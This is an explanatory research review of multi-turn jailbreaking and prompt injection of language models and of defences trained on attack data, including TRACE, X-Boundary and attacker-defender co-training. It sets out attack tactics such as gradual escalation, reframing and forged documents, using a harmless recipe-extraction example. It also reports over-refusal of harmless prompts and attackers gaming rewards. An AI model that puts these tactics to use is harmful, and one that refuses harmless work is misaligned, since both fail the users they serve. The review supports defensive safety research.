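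Models now seem to be ahead of humans at a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to carry out these attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it on scenarios from a late-2025 challenge in which human red teamers had taken part. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could first try out drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which had trained in this kind of trial and error, succeeded in far more scenarios than either the humans or GPT-5.5.

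Testing drafts and learning from the results would also help an attacker in a long conversation. However, in these scenarios the attacker plants text and never has to keep a suspicious target talking. Some of GPT-Red's training involved multi-turn attacks, but the comparison with human attackers covered only prompt injection.

The average result in a competition can also make human attackers look weaker than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that entrants range from experts to beginners, and some just send the same thing over and over.

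The comparison also depends on whether success is measured per attempt or per hour, because a program can make far more attempts than a person. Suppose that in an hour, a person gets the walnut sauce recipe once in 20 attempts, while a program gets it ten times in 1,000 attempts. The person's success rate per attempt is five times higher, but the program gets the recipe ten times as often per hour. A developer who wants training data would probably prefer the program, but the person is the bigger threat to a service that blocks users after a few suspicious messages.

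### Why security puzzles are a different task

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that automation succeeded more often than manual work (69.5% versus 47.6%), apparently the opposite of Scale AI's result. They analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode hosts hacking puzzles.

These rates are the share of user-puzzle pairs in which the user eventually solved the puzzle. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Users automated at least some of their attempts in 347 pairs. They solved the puzzle in 76.9% of the 160 pairs that were fully automated and 63.1% of the 187 that also involved manual work. "Automated" means that a program sent the messages, perhaps just trying variations of a phrase, and a language model didn't have to write them. The analysis therefore compares people who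 used programs with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about attacker models.

The comparison favors automation because the two groups differed from the start. Someone who writes a program for a puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than someone who tries a few messages and leaves. The median user made only 18 attempts, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people have no reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so automation is concentrated on the hard ones. They suggest that this bias may exaggerate automation's advantage on the hardest puzzles. It may also explain why successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6.

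Automation also allowed many more attempts per session, though it isn't clear how many more. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But at that average, the 868 sessions classified as automated would total more than 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the dataset's total leaves roughly 70 per automated session, still about nine times the manual average.

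Even without these problems, the puzzles would be a poor stand-in for jailbreaking. In many of them, the user has to extract a secret string, called a flag, that the model has instructions to protect. In the restaurant, this would be like getting the assistant to reveal one code word. Three differences make the task well suited to automation:

- The site can check a flag exactly, so a program always knows whether it has won. Whether a reply fulfils a harmful goal is a matter of degree, and judges often disagree.
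- A flag can slip out by accident. In one database puzzle, a program failed 613 times before a slightly misspelled table name made the model reveal the flag while it was explaining its refusal. A complete and correct set of instructions is much less likely to appear that way.
- Failed attempts cost little, since users can simply try again. On a chat service, hundreds of failed attempts might get an account blocked.

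### Tactics and persistence

Scale AI sorts human tactics into seven categories, which it developed over dozens of commercial projects:

| Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks openly for the harmful content |
| Hidden intention streamline | Takes a series of steps that look harmless one by one |
| Request framing | Sets the request in a fictional, urgent or emotional situation |
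| Obfuscation | Buries or disguises the harmful part of a message |
| Output format | Asks for a particular format or style |
| Echoing | Gets the target to repeat, confirm or expand a statement |
| Injection | Supplies specific material that steers the reply toward a particular result |

In this report's terms, the second category covers gradual escalation and decomposition, and the third is reframing. Direct requests, hidden intentions and obfuscation worked against all four defenses. The exact counts are less informative because red teamers gave each conversation only one label, even when they combined several tactics.

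Attacker models can use most of these tactics too. Crescendo relies mainly on hidden intentions, X-Teaming combines them with framing, and GOAT's instructions include ways to control the form of a reply. A well-instructed model's range of tactics therefore isn't obviously narrower than a person's, though it may be narrower in practice because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few framings that work.

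The human red teamers' clearest strength in the study was adapting to each defense. In an optional survey, they said that circuit breakers made the model produce gibberish after certain words, so they worked out which words triggered it and discussed the subject without them. One red teamer constantly used a fictional setting because it worked so well on DERTA and CYGNET, but switched to a different tone for LAT, against which the setting was almost useless. These are anecdotes from a few people, but they show red teamers applying what they learned from one goal and defense to the next.

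Most prompted attackers start each goal from scratch. X-Teaming learns from replies within a conversation, but it doesn't use the results of one goal to plan the next. Attackers can carry lessons across goals through training or, as in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, through records of failed attempts. Human and automated attacks can also overlap. One red teamer in the 2024 study had another language model write a fake scholarly article to convince the target.

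Attacker models should be more persistent than humans because they don't get tired or bored, but how much persistence helps depends on the target. Red teamers could often get DERTA to comply again after a refusal, whereas with circuit breakers, a single bad reply usually meant they had to go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start over.

Human and model attackers are harder to compare when an attack requires domain knowledge. In a second experiment by Li, Han and colleagues, Scale AI's red teamers attacked a model whose training was meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. They ended the experiment after 240 hours of work on 43 questions, more than five hours per question. The red teamers still beat the six automated attacks combined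 by 25.6 points, but the researchers suspect that highly technical goals require specialist attackers. An attacker model might supply some of that specialist knowledge cheaply if its safety training doesn't prevent this, but the experiment didn't test that possibility.

Many of the successful human conversations are in a public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which has 537 conversations and 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 per conversation. It includes the main tactic, the time taken and the red teamer's comments, but not the target's replies. Researchers have since used MHJ to test defenses. The dataset is incomplete because Scale AI removed sensitive material, including many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The red teamers succeeded 685 times on HarmBench goals alone, so MHJ must omit at least 148 successful conversations. They also shared a language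 and nationality, so MHJ represents a narrower range of people than might attack a public chatbot.

### Measuring variety

Rahman and colleagues argue that earlier multi-turn attacks lacked the strategic diversity of human red teamers, and they measured how much X-Teaming improved on this. They used MiniLMv2, a small language model, to turn each attack plan into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Plans with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A common diversity score for n plans is the average distance between all pairs:

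D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here eᵢ is the embedding of plan i, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. X-Teaming's plans scored 0.702 and ActorAttack's scored 0.278. For the messages the attackers actually sent, the scores were 0.466 and 0.288, so X-Teaming's lead was 0.424 in the plans but only 0.178 in the messages.

Distance between embeddings is a weak measure of strategic variety because it responds to the subject and wording of a plan as well as to its tactic. Two pairs of plans for the walnut sauce show the difference:

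| Pair of plans | Text | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| A purchasing clerk needs an order list; a festival organizer needs a packing list | Very different | The same, a practical task that requires the quantities |
| A purchasing clerk asks for an order list; the same clerk asks the assistant to correct a list of guesses | Similar | Different, since one asks for information and the other invites corrections |

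The score would probably rate the first pair as more diverse, but a defense that learned to handle the clerk's order list would have a good chance of handling the organizer's packing list too. The score is especially likely to overstate the diversity of X-Teaming's plans. X-Teaming's planner receives its earlier plans along with instructions to choose new personas, settings and approaches, and changing the persona or setting changes a plan's text even if the tactic stays the same.

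The score also doesn't measure whether a plan works. Fifty very different plans could get a high score even if only one of them succeeded. Since the comparison is between two attacker models, it doesn't show how close either comes to the variety of plans that human attackers use.

A better test would give people and attacker models the same goals and targets, then have reviewers label the tactics in each successful conversation without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Counting the different tactics that succeeded on each goal would measure variety better than the distance between texts does. The human conversations in MHJ already have tactic labels, but reviewers would have to record every tactic in a conversation, since skilled attackers often combine them.

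## How do attack conversations become safety training data, and what does the training cost?

A successful attack ends with the target giving the attacker what it wanted, so a developer can't simply train a model to imitate the recorded conversation. At least one reply has to change. Which reply the developer changes, and what goes in its place, largely determines what the defender learns. (The defender is the target model while it trains to resist attacks.)

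### From an attack to a training example

The process usually has seven steps:

1. The developer chooses harmful goals. For XGuard-Train, a dataset made with X-Teaming, Rahman and colleagues sampled 10,000 goals from 13 risk categories.
2. One or more attackers pursue each goal against a target.
3. A judge finds the harmful replies.
4. The developer decides on which turn the defender should change course.
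5. A person or a model writes a better reply for that turn.
6. The developer adds ordinary conversations, so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything.
7. The defender trains on the mixture, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning or some combination.

The judge's mistakes in step 3 can do more damage in training data than in a test. A harmful reply that the judge misses only lowers the measured success rate in a test, but it may stay in a training set as an example to imitate. When the judge wrongly flags a good answer as harmful, a refusal replaces it.

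Such mistakes can be common. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) compared four existing judges with human labels on 100 attacks. A GPT-4o judge missed 72% of the harmful replies, and the best of the four missed 39%. The target models often added warnings to their harmful plans, which led the judges to misclassify them. A judge with new instructions missed only 6%.

Developers can still use the harmful replies in preference training, which needs a rejected response in each pair. They can also use the conversations to train a separate moderator, as *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) does with dialogues that include written safety reasoning.

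### Five training items from one conversation

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, turn a conversation of T turns into T training items. Each item contains the conversation up to one user message, a label and the reply that the defender should give. (Their method, the TRACE defense, is unrelated to the attacker-training method of the same name.)

The five-turn attack on the kitchen assistant would give five items. The labels here are illustrative and follow the TRACE defense's scale, which runs from 1 (no sign of harm) to 5 (openly harmful).

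| Turn | Latest message | Risk score | Action | Desired reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do cooks thicken nut sauces? | 1 | ALLOW | A short history |
| 2 | What do diners say about the house sauce? | 1 | ALLOW | Smoky, sharp and a little sweet |
| 3 | Which allergens does it contain? | 2 | ALLOW | Walnut, mustard and celery |
| 4 | What are the quantities? | 5 | DECLINE | A refusal, with an offer to explain nut sauces in general |
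| 5 | What should the storeroom set out for forty portions? | 4 | DECLINE | A refusal, with a suggestion to ask the head chef for the order |

Only the last item reverses what the assistant did in the recorded conversation. The others train the defender to keep answering until there is a reason to stop.

None of these items calls for CAUTION, the middle action, which is for a user who seems to be heading toward something harmful but hasn't asked for it yet. If the attacker had responded to the refusal on turn 4 by asking how the kitchen stores the sauce, the risk score might be 3. The assistant would explain how to keep nut sauces fresh without mentioning batch sizes.

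Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the labels and sees each conversation only up to the latest user message, so the label for the allergens question reflects what the defender could have known at the time. If a developer labeled every turn as an attack because the whole conversation was one, the defender would learn to withhold allergen information.

To check the labels, two graduate students independently labeled 200 items. Agreement on the choice of action, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.92 between the students and 0.81 to 0.82 between Claude and each student. Part of the difference comes from the boundary between scores 3 and 4, where a one-point change in score changes the action from a cautious answer to a refusal.

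*Not All Turns Matter* chooses turns by their effect on the attack. Reusing the deletion test from attacker training, it labels an earlier turn latent-risk if the attack fails without it. It labels the final turn of a successful attack direct-harm. It rewrites the replies to each kind in a different style, so that the defender can intervene before the harmful request arrives. *MTSA* (2025) also takes later turns into account, using future rewards to train the defender on the dangerous rounds of a conversation.

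The problem with this approach is that a turn can be essential to an attack and still deserve a full answer. In the earlier worked example, deleting the allergens question lowered the attacker's final score more than deleting any other turn. But a guest could become seriously ill if a restaurant assistant became evasive about allergens.

### How the datasets differ

| Dataset | Attack data | Source of the attacks | What the defender learns from |
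|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | 1,680 conversations | ActorAttack | Refusals |
| Red Queen Guard | 11,200 preference pairs | 40 prepared scenarios | A safe reply preferred to a harmful one |
| XGuard-Train | About 30,000 conversations | X-Teaming | Refusals in place of the harmful replies |
| The TRACE defense | 4,000 conversations | Five attackers | A label and a reply for every turn |

XGuard-Train is about 18 times as large as SafeMTData, but its conversations are about as long, averaging 5.10 turns compared with 5.08. Its main advantages are the number of goals and the variety of X-Teaming's personas and settings. Ren and colleagues built SafeMTData to cover harmless-looking questions related to a harmful subject, because ordinary safety training concentrates on openly harmful requests.

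A large dataset can still be repetitive. Jiang and colleagues combined 1,400 harmful actions with 40 scenarios to get 56,000 attacks. The scenarios vary in occupation, relationship and length, but in all of them the user claims to be preventing someone else's wrongdoing. The training set for Red Queen Guard is a fifth of that size, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote its preferred replies. Jiang and colleagues report that the trained model resists their attack more than 99% of the time, but this is little evidence that it resists other tactics.

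The data for the TRACE defense comes from more varied attack methods but covers far fewer goals. Miah and colleagues ran Crescendo, ActorAttack, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ICON, which hides the request in a forged document. They used three combinations of attacker and target models, so the conversations include different reactions to similar messages. The attacks cover only 300 goals, and the researchers reserved 120 of those for the final test.

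They also collected 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 about sensitive but legitimate subjects. They count 4,900 training conversations in total, which they divided into 18,200 items.

### How the TRACE defense decides

Before each reply, the defender writes an assessment that the user doesn't see:

1. It lists any cues of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as gradual escalation, splitting a task, claiming authority, using a fictional setting or exploiting an earlier refusal.
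2. It makes the strongest case that the user is innocent and the strongest case that the user is hostile, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It chooses the action that goes with the score: ALLOW for 1 or 2, CAUTION for 3, and DECLINE for 4 or 5.

The innocent reading of the storeroom message is that someone has to set out the ingredients. The hostile reading is that the same user asked for the quantities one turn earlier and is now trying another way to get them. The two ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so both can be high when the evidence is ambiguous. Miah and colleagues include both readings so that the model doesn't settle on its first impression and, for example, refuse because a subject sounds sensitive.

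Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 12,500 items, where the defender learns to imitate the assessments and replies. For attack conversations, Miah and colleagues replace the recorded reply only when the label is DECLINE, so an item labeled CAUTION keeps the attacked model's original reply, which may be more detailed than a cautious answer should be.

The second stage is a variant of GRPO on 5,700 items, which can correct some of these replies. The reward has three parts:

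R = 0.3 × risk + 0.2 × cues + 0.5 × answer

- The risk part is 1 if the defender's risk score matches the label, −0.2 if it is one point too high, −0.4 if it is one point too low, and −1 for a larger error.
- The cue part is (c − (m + f)/2) / n, with a minimum of −1. Here n is the number of cues in the label, and c, m and f are the numbers of correct, missed and false cues. If the label has no cues, the defender gets 1 for listing none and loses 0.5 for each false one, down to −1.
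- The answer part depends mostly (80%) on whether a judge model finds the reply suitable for the correct action. The other 20% depends on whether the defender's action matches its own risk score.

Suppose the label for the storeroom message has two cues, gradual escalation and exploiting a refusal, while the allergens question has none. The rewards would be:

| Defender's attempt | Risk | Cues | Answer | Total |
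|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the allergens, with a correct assessment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses to list them, with a risk score of 4 and one false cue | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Refuses the storeroom list, with a correct assessment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives part of the storeroom list, with a risk score of 3 and one missed cue | −0.4 | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Gives the whole recipe, with a risk score of 1 and no cues | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

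Refusing to list the allergens carries the same penalty as giving away the recipe, which removes the usual incentive to refuse when in doubt.

The defender makes eight attempts at each item. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, as in ordinary GRPO, but doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation.

The reward doesn't evaluate the two readings of the user, so only the supervised stage trains them directly. When the hostile reading scores 5 or 6, the defender's actions shift from refusals to full answers as the innocent reading's score rises from 2 to 8. But this pattern doesn't prove that the readings determine the action, because the model could be generating scores to fit an action it was already likely to take.

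The reward may also discourage helpful refusals. The defender's instructions require it to offer a related alternative when it declines. On a DECLINE turn, though, a bare refusal receives the full 1 from the judge's rating, while a partial answer with useful, harmless information receives 0. In one published example, the defender opens its refusal with a stock phrase that its instructions forbid and offers no specific alternative.

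### Innocent conversations that look like attacks

An attacker that escalates gradually opens with questions that innocent users also ask, so a defender has little to detect at first. On the first turn of the test attacks, the TRACE defense found a cue 4% of the time and chose ALLOW 97% of the time. By the seventh turn, it found a cue 85% of the time and chose DECLINE 76% of the time.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the kitchen assistant about nut sauces, then the house sauce, then its allergens, and one of them wants to steal the recipe. An assistant that refuses on the third turn stops one attack and withholds allergen information from the other 999 people. In the training data, however, most conversations that open this way may be attacks, so a model could easily learn that these questions usually lead to one. Rahman and colleagues used two safety conversations for each item of general training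 data.

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding one component at a time to the safety training of Qwen2.5 7B. The figures are the shares of harmless prompts that the model refused on four over-refusal tests.

| Training | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 6.0% | 19.3% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Single-turn attack data | 9.2% | 19.0% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
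| Multi-turn attack data added | 20.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| Sensitive but legitimate examples added | 18.0% | 28.3% | 6.3% | 25.0% |
| Separation inside the model added | 10.4% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 15.0% |

Training on the multi-turn data reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 63% to 15.5%, but refusals of harmless prompts on PHTest tripled. Adding legitimate examples almost eliminated over-refusal on OR-Bench, which came from the same source as the examples. It did little for XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand. Legitimate examples seem to help mostly with questions that resemble them. Adding more examples reduced over-refusal further, but it also made attacks much more successful.

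The last row adds X-Boundary's main idea, separating harmful and legitimate replies in the model's internal representations. The list of allergens and the full recipe are about the same sauce, so their representations may be close together, in which case training that disrupts one can also disrupt the other. When Lu and colleagues plotted representations after four other kinds of safety training, some legitimate replies were mixed in with the harmful ones.

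X-Boundary combines three losses. Let e₀(x) be the representation of an exchange x before training and e(x) its representation during training.

| Loss | Formula | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | ‖e(x) − e₀(x)‖ | Keeps ordinary answers, the allergen list and refusals where they were |
| Erase | max(0, cos(e(h), e₀(h))) | Moves the leaked recipe, h, away from its old representation |
| Separate | max(0, cos(e(r), e₀(b))) | Moves refusals to recipe requests, r, away from the allergen list, b |

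The erase and separate losses fall to zero once the two representations are at right angles, so training doesn't push them further apart. The other two losses together move most harmful replies toward refusals, so the separate loss keeps those replies away from the allergen list by keeping refusals away from it. The erase and separate losses have the most weight early in training, and the weight gradually shifts to the retain loss.

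The separation isn't complete. On PHTest, X-Boundary at least doubled the refusal rates of the three 7B and 8B models in the main comparison. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 13.7% to 28.7%. That is far below the 52.0% it reached with circuit breakers, but a user with a legitimate sensitive question would still notice the change.

### What the 93.3% compliance rate measures

Miah and colleagues address over-refusal with the 600 sensitive but legitimate conversations. To make each one, a language model takes a prompt that a safe model should answer and writes up to three earlier turns that escalate toward it, so the conversation resembles an attack but ends with a legitimate question. In the restaurant, a cook might ask about nut sauces, then the house version, and finally whether a guest with a celery allergy can eat it.

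They then tested Llama 3.1 8B with several kinds of safety training. The table shows how often each version fully answered harmless prompts.

| Version | PHTest | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| XGuard-Train | 83.3% | 91.6% | 87.5% |
| Red Queen Guard | 71.1% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 44.1% | 62.0% | 53.1% |
| The TRACE defense, supervised stage only | 85.8% | 94.4% | 90.1% |
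| The TRACE defense, both stages | 93.0% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

The TRACE defense answered about as many harmless prompts as the original model. Reasoning before answering can't fully explain this, because STAIR also reasons first and had the lowest compliance rate. STAIR was trained on single-turn examples. Most of the gain from the TRACE defense's second stage was on PHTest, which is consistent with a reward that heavily penalizes unnecessary refusals.

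However, both tests use single prompts. They show that the defender doesn't refuse a question just because it sounds sensitive, but they don't measure how it treats an innocent user who asks several sensitive questions in a row. The TRACE defense found almost no cues in benign multi-turn conversations, but that would be an easy test if those conversations were ordinary chats. A better test would pair each attack with a legitimate conversation that has the same first few turns, then measure how often the defender refuses the final request in the legitimate one.

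### Losses in other abilities

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. The most alarming figure comes from X-Teaming's tests of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The version that trained on general data alone got 70% right. Adding SafeMTData reduced this to 33%, and adding XGuard-Train instead reduced it to 63%. Two other studies trained a version of the same model on SafeMTData and found much smaller drops:

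| Study | GSM8K without SafeMTData | GSM8K with SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 33% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | 80.7% | 76.4% |

The 37-point drop on GSM8K probably isn't purely a loss of mathematical ability, because accuracy on MATH, which has harder problems than GSM8K's grade-school ones, rose from 15% to 19% in the same row of X-Teaming's results. The model may have begun writing its answers in a form that the GSM8K scorer didn't recognize. Differences in the training setup could also have contributed.

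A loss of four to six points is a more plausible estimate for SafeMTData on this model, and the loss varies between models and skills. Rahman and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B on SafeMTData lowered its GSM8K score by only two points, and training it on XGuard-Train didn't lower the score at all. But when Lu and colleagues trained a Mistral model on SafeMTData, its score on a coding test fell from 34.8% to 27.4%.

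More selective training data seems to do less harm to a model's general abilities. With the turn-level preference data from *Not All Turns Matter*, the GSM8K score fell by two points instead of 5.5. The TRACE defense lowered scores by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on a test of common sense, but raised them by 6.7 on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. That gain may not come from its safety data, since the defense adds reasoning before every answer.

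That reasoning also makes the defender slower and more expensive to run, even when users ask for nothing harmful. The hidden assessment averages 251 tokens per turn in benign conversations and 521 in attacks.

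## What happens when attacker and defender are trained together?

A fixed set of recorded attacks becomes less useful as attackers move to tactics it doesn't contain. The developer can run the attacker again, collect the new conversations and retrain the defender, but the attacker can then change tactics again. Co-training updates both models in the same run, each against the other's latest version, which shortens this cycle to one or a few training steps.

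Training against a fixed opponent also makes the attacker's tactics less varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and 86.3% of the attacks ended up using the same tactic. (This is a different team from Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank.) When the defender learned as well, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks, presumably because a tactic stops working once the defender can resist it.

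### One round of the game

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), trains two separate models at the same time. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models but freezes one while the other learns. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) build on MAGIC in *DACE* and try to keep the attacks varied.

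A round of training is similar in all four:

1. The system picks a request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts.
2. The attacker rewrites it. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender replies.
4. A judge evaluates the reply, and the result becomes a training signal for one or both sides.

The harmless requests matter because without them the defender could win every round by refusing.

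| System | Models | Updates | Attacker's reward | What the attacker writes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One, in both roles | Both roles together | Opposite of the defender's | One message |
| AdvGame | Two | Both models together | Swapped, not opposite | One message |
| MAGIC | Two | Alternating | Opposite of the defender's | One message |
| DACE | Two | Alternating | Opposite, plus a bonus for rare tactics | One message |

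None of the published training algorithms includes a real conversation. Wen and colleagues call MAGIC a "multi-turn" framework, but in its algorithm the attacker writes one message and the defender answers once. They also describe a conversational mode, in which new instructions let the attacker take earlier replies into account, but it isn't clear whether the attacker trained in that mode. Wen and colleagues list MTSA, which does train a defender on conversations, among earlier methods that rely on partly fixed or offline attackers.

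Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but Wen and colleagues argue that the two goals pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Paulus and colleagues add that a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed to is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

### Should the rewards be exact opposites?

In Self-RedTeam, the defender gains or loses points for whether its reply is harmless and for whether it was right to refuse. The attacker gets the same number with the sign reversed. If each part is worth one point, the kitchen assistant's rewards look like this (leaving out smaller rewards for formatting and for keeping the request's original intent):

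| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| The recipe | Reveals it | −2 | +2 |
| The recipe | Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| The allergens | Lists them | +2 | −2 |
| The allergens | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The gibberish row assumes that the judge classifies nonsense as harmless and not as a refusal. The attacker would then do better by confusing the assistant than by getting a proper refusal, even though it would get no information about the recipe. Paulus and colleagues object to exactly opposite rewards because causing nonsense is too easy and training against it doesn't make the defender robust.

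AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. When the request is for the recipe, the defender should deflect by offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker does well if the defender complies. When the request is for the allergens, the defender should comply, and the attacker does well if the defender deflects. A gibberish response neither complies nor deflects, so the attacker has little reason to try to elicit one.

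AdvGame's judge also compares replies instead of scoring them. The attacker writes two versions of each message, and the defender writes two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares those two replies to decide which version worked better. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly improved defender. Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because they expect a language model to choose between two replies more reliably than it can score one.

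### The equilibrium argument

Liu and colleagues support Self-RedTeam with a theorem. The attacker and defender play for a single reward R, which depends on the message q and the reply r:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average R(q, r)

An unsafe reply is worth −1, a refusal 0 and a helpful safe reply up to 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem states that at such an equilibrium the defender is safe against every possible message, as judged by the reward model. The proof is short:

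1. Suppose that some message still gets an unsafe reply, worth −1.
2. The attacker could send that message every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible value. At an equilibrium the attacker can't improve, so the value must already be −1.
3. The defender could then refuse everything, which would raise the value to 0.
4. But the defender can't improve at an equilibrium either. So no such message exists.

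The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each message. Real replies are partly random, so the proof only limits the average score. An assistant that leaked the recipe 40% of the time and earned the full 1 point for a helpful safe answer the other 60% would average 0.2, which is better than refusing.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every message, including messages the attacker never sends. Refusal is always available and always better than an unsafe reply, so this defender never gives an unsafe reply. However, the proof doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so the theorem doesn't show that playing against an attacker will produce such a defender.

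Both theorems also rely on the judge. "Safe" means the judge approves the reply, so a defender at equilibrium could give a harmful reply every time if the judge always missed the harm. This is a real concern because Jiang and colleagues found that judges often miss harmful replies.

Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to a game in which the defender isn't allowed to refuse harmless requests. The third step of their proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids, so the proof doesn't carry over unchanged, although they say it does. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could take its place, but it would have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and gradual attacks work by making that difficult.

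### Why training can stop short

Liu and colleagues point out that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Each side sees only a sample of the other's behavior and improves in small steps. If the attacker's search is too narrow to find the remaining weaknesses, both sides can stop improving while the defender is still vulnerable.

Training in MAGIC may have stabilized because the attacker became weak. Wen and colleagues report that the attacker had more and more trouble finding effective attacks, and they interpret the resulting stability as an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it hadn't trained against. After 300 steps of training, it succeeded on 14.3% of requests, while an untrained attacker succeeded on 33.5% in the same test.

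AdvGame's equilibrium is different because each model also pays a price, β, for moving away from its starting version. The defender's best strategy is then

M*(r | q) ∝ M₀(r | q) × exp(R / β)

where M₀ is the starting model. With β at 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues used, a reply worth one point less becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the alternative (e¹⁰), but it never becomes impossible. This ideal defender also knows the original request and whether it was harmful. The real defender sees only the attacker's rewritten version and has to work out the rest.

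### Strategy collapse

Yu and colleagues define two ways co-training can go wrong. In one, called strategy collapse, the attacker settles on a few tactics that earn high rewards, so the defender trains on only a small part of the attacks it could face.

To measure this, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 types of harm by 10 styles of attack, which gives 120 cells. Collapse occurs when

H(p) / log 120 < τ

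and most attacks fall in a few cells. Here p is the share of attacks in each cell, τ is a chosen threshold, and H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The ratio is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every attack is in the same cell.

For the walnut sauce, suppose there are only four tactics: a storeroom list, a fictional scene, notes to correct and a claim of permission from the head chef. The denominator is then log 4. An attacker that uses each tactic a quarter of the time has a ratio of 1. If it uses the storeroom list 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.12.

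DACE gives the attacker a bonus for attacks in neglected cells. The bonus is how much the new attack would increase the entropy of the stored attacks, divided by the largest increase any single attack could cause. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full 1 point, and one that makes the spread less even earns nothing. A failed attack gets half the bonus. Because the attacker declares its own tactic, it could in principle collect bonuses by repeating an attack under false labels. Yu and colleagues check for this afterwards.

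In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacker used 106 of the 120 cells and MAGIC's used 55. But the two were almost equally varied by the entropy ratio used to define collapse. Their entropies were 3.457 and 3.382, which are 0.72 and 0.71 of the maximum of 4.787. DACE's attacker apparently used most of its additional cells rarely.

The stronger evidence for the bonus is that DACE's attacker kept improving. After 300 steps it succeeded on 67.7% of requests against the four unfamiliar models, whereas MAGIC's attacker had fallen to 14.3% on the same test.

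### Forgetting earlier attacks

The second failure is adversarial forgetting. As the attacker moves to new tactics, the defender stops practicing against the old ones and may lose its resistance to them. Yu and colleagues measure this as

F(t₀, t) = average over x in H(t₀) of [ASRₜ(x) − ASRₜ₀(x)]

where H(t₀) is the set of attacks that succeeded at step t₀, and ASRₜ(x) is how often attack x succeeds when replayed against the defender at step t. Forgetting occurs when F is above a small tolerance. Suppose two attacks on the kitchen assistant succeeded 50% and 60% of the time at step 100, and 70% and 80% at step 300. F is then 0.2.

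The formula can miss forgetting in the ordinary sense. Suppose the storeroom attack works 60% of the time at step 100. Training cuts this to 10% by step 200, the attacker switches to other attacks, and by step 300 the storeroom attack's success rate is back up to 50%. The assistant has lost most of what it learned, but F(100, 300) is −0.1. Comparing the rate at step 300 with the lowest rate since step 100 would detect the relapse.

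DACE's remedy is to store successful attacks and mix some of them into the defender's later training. Each stored attack has a count of successes, s, and failures, f, and its estimated threat is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

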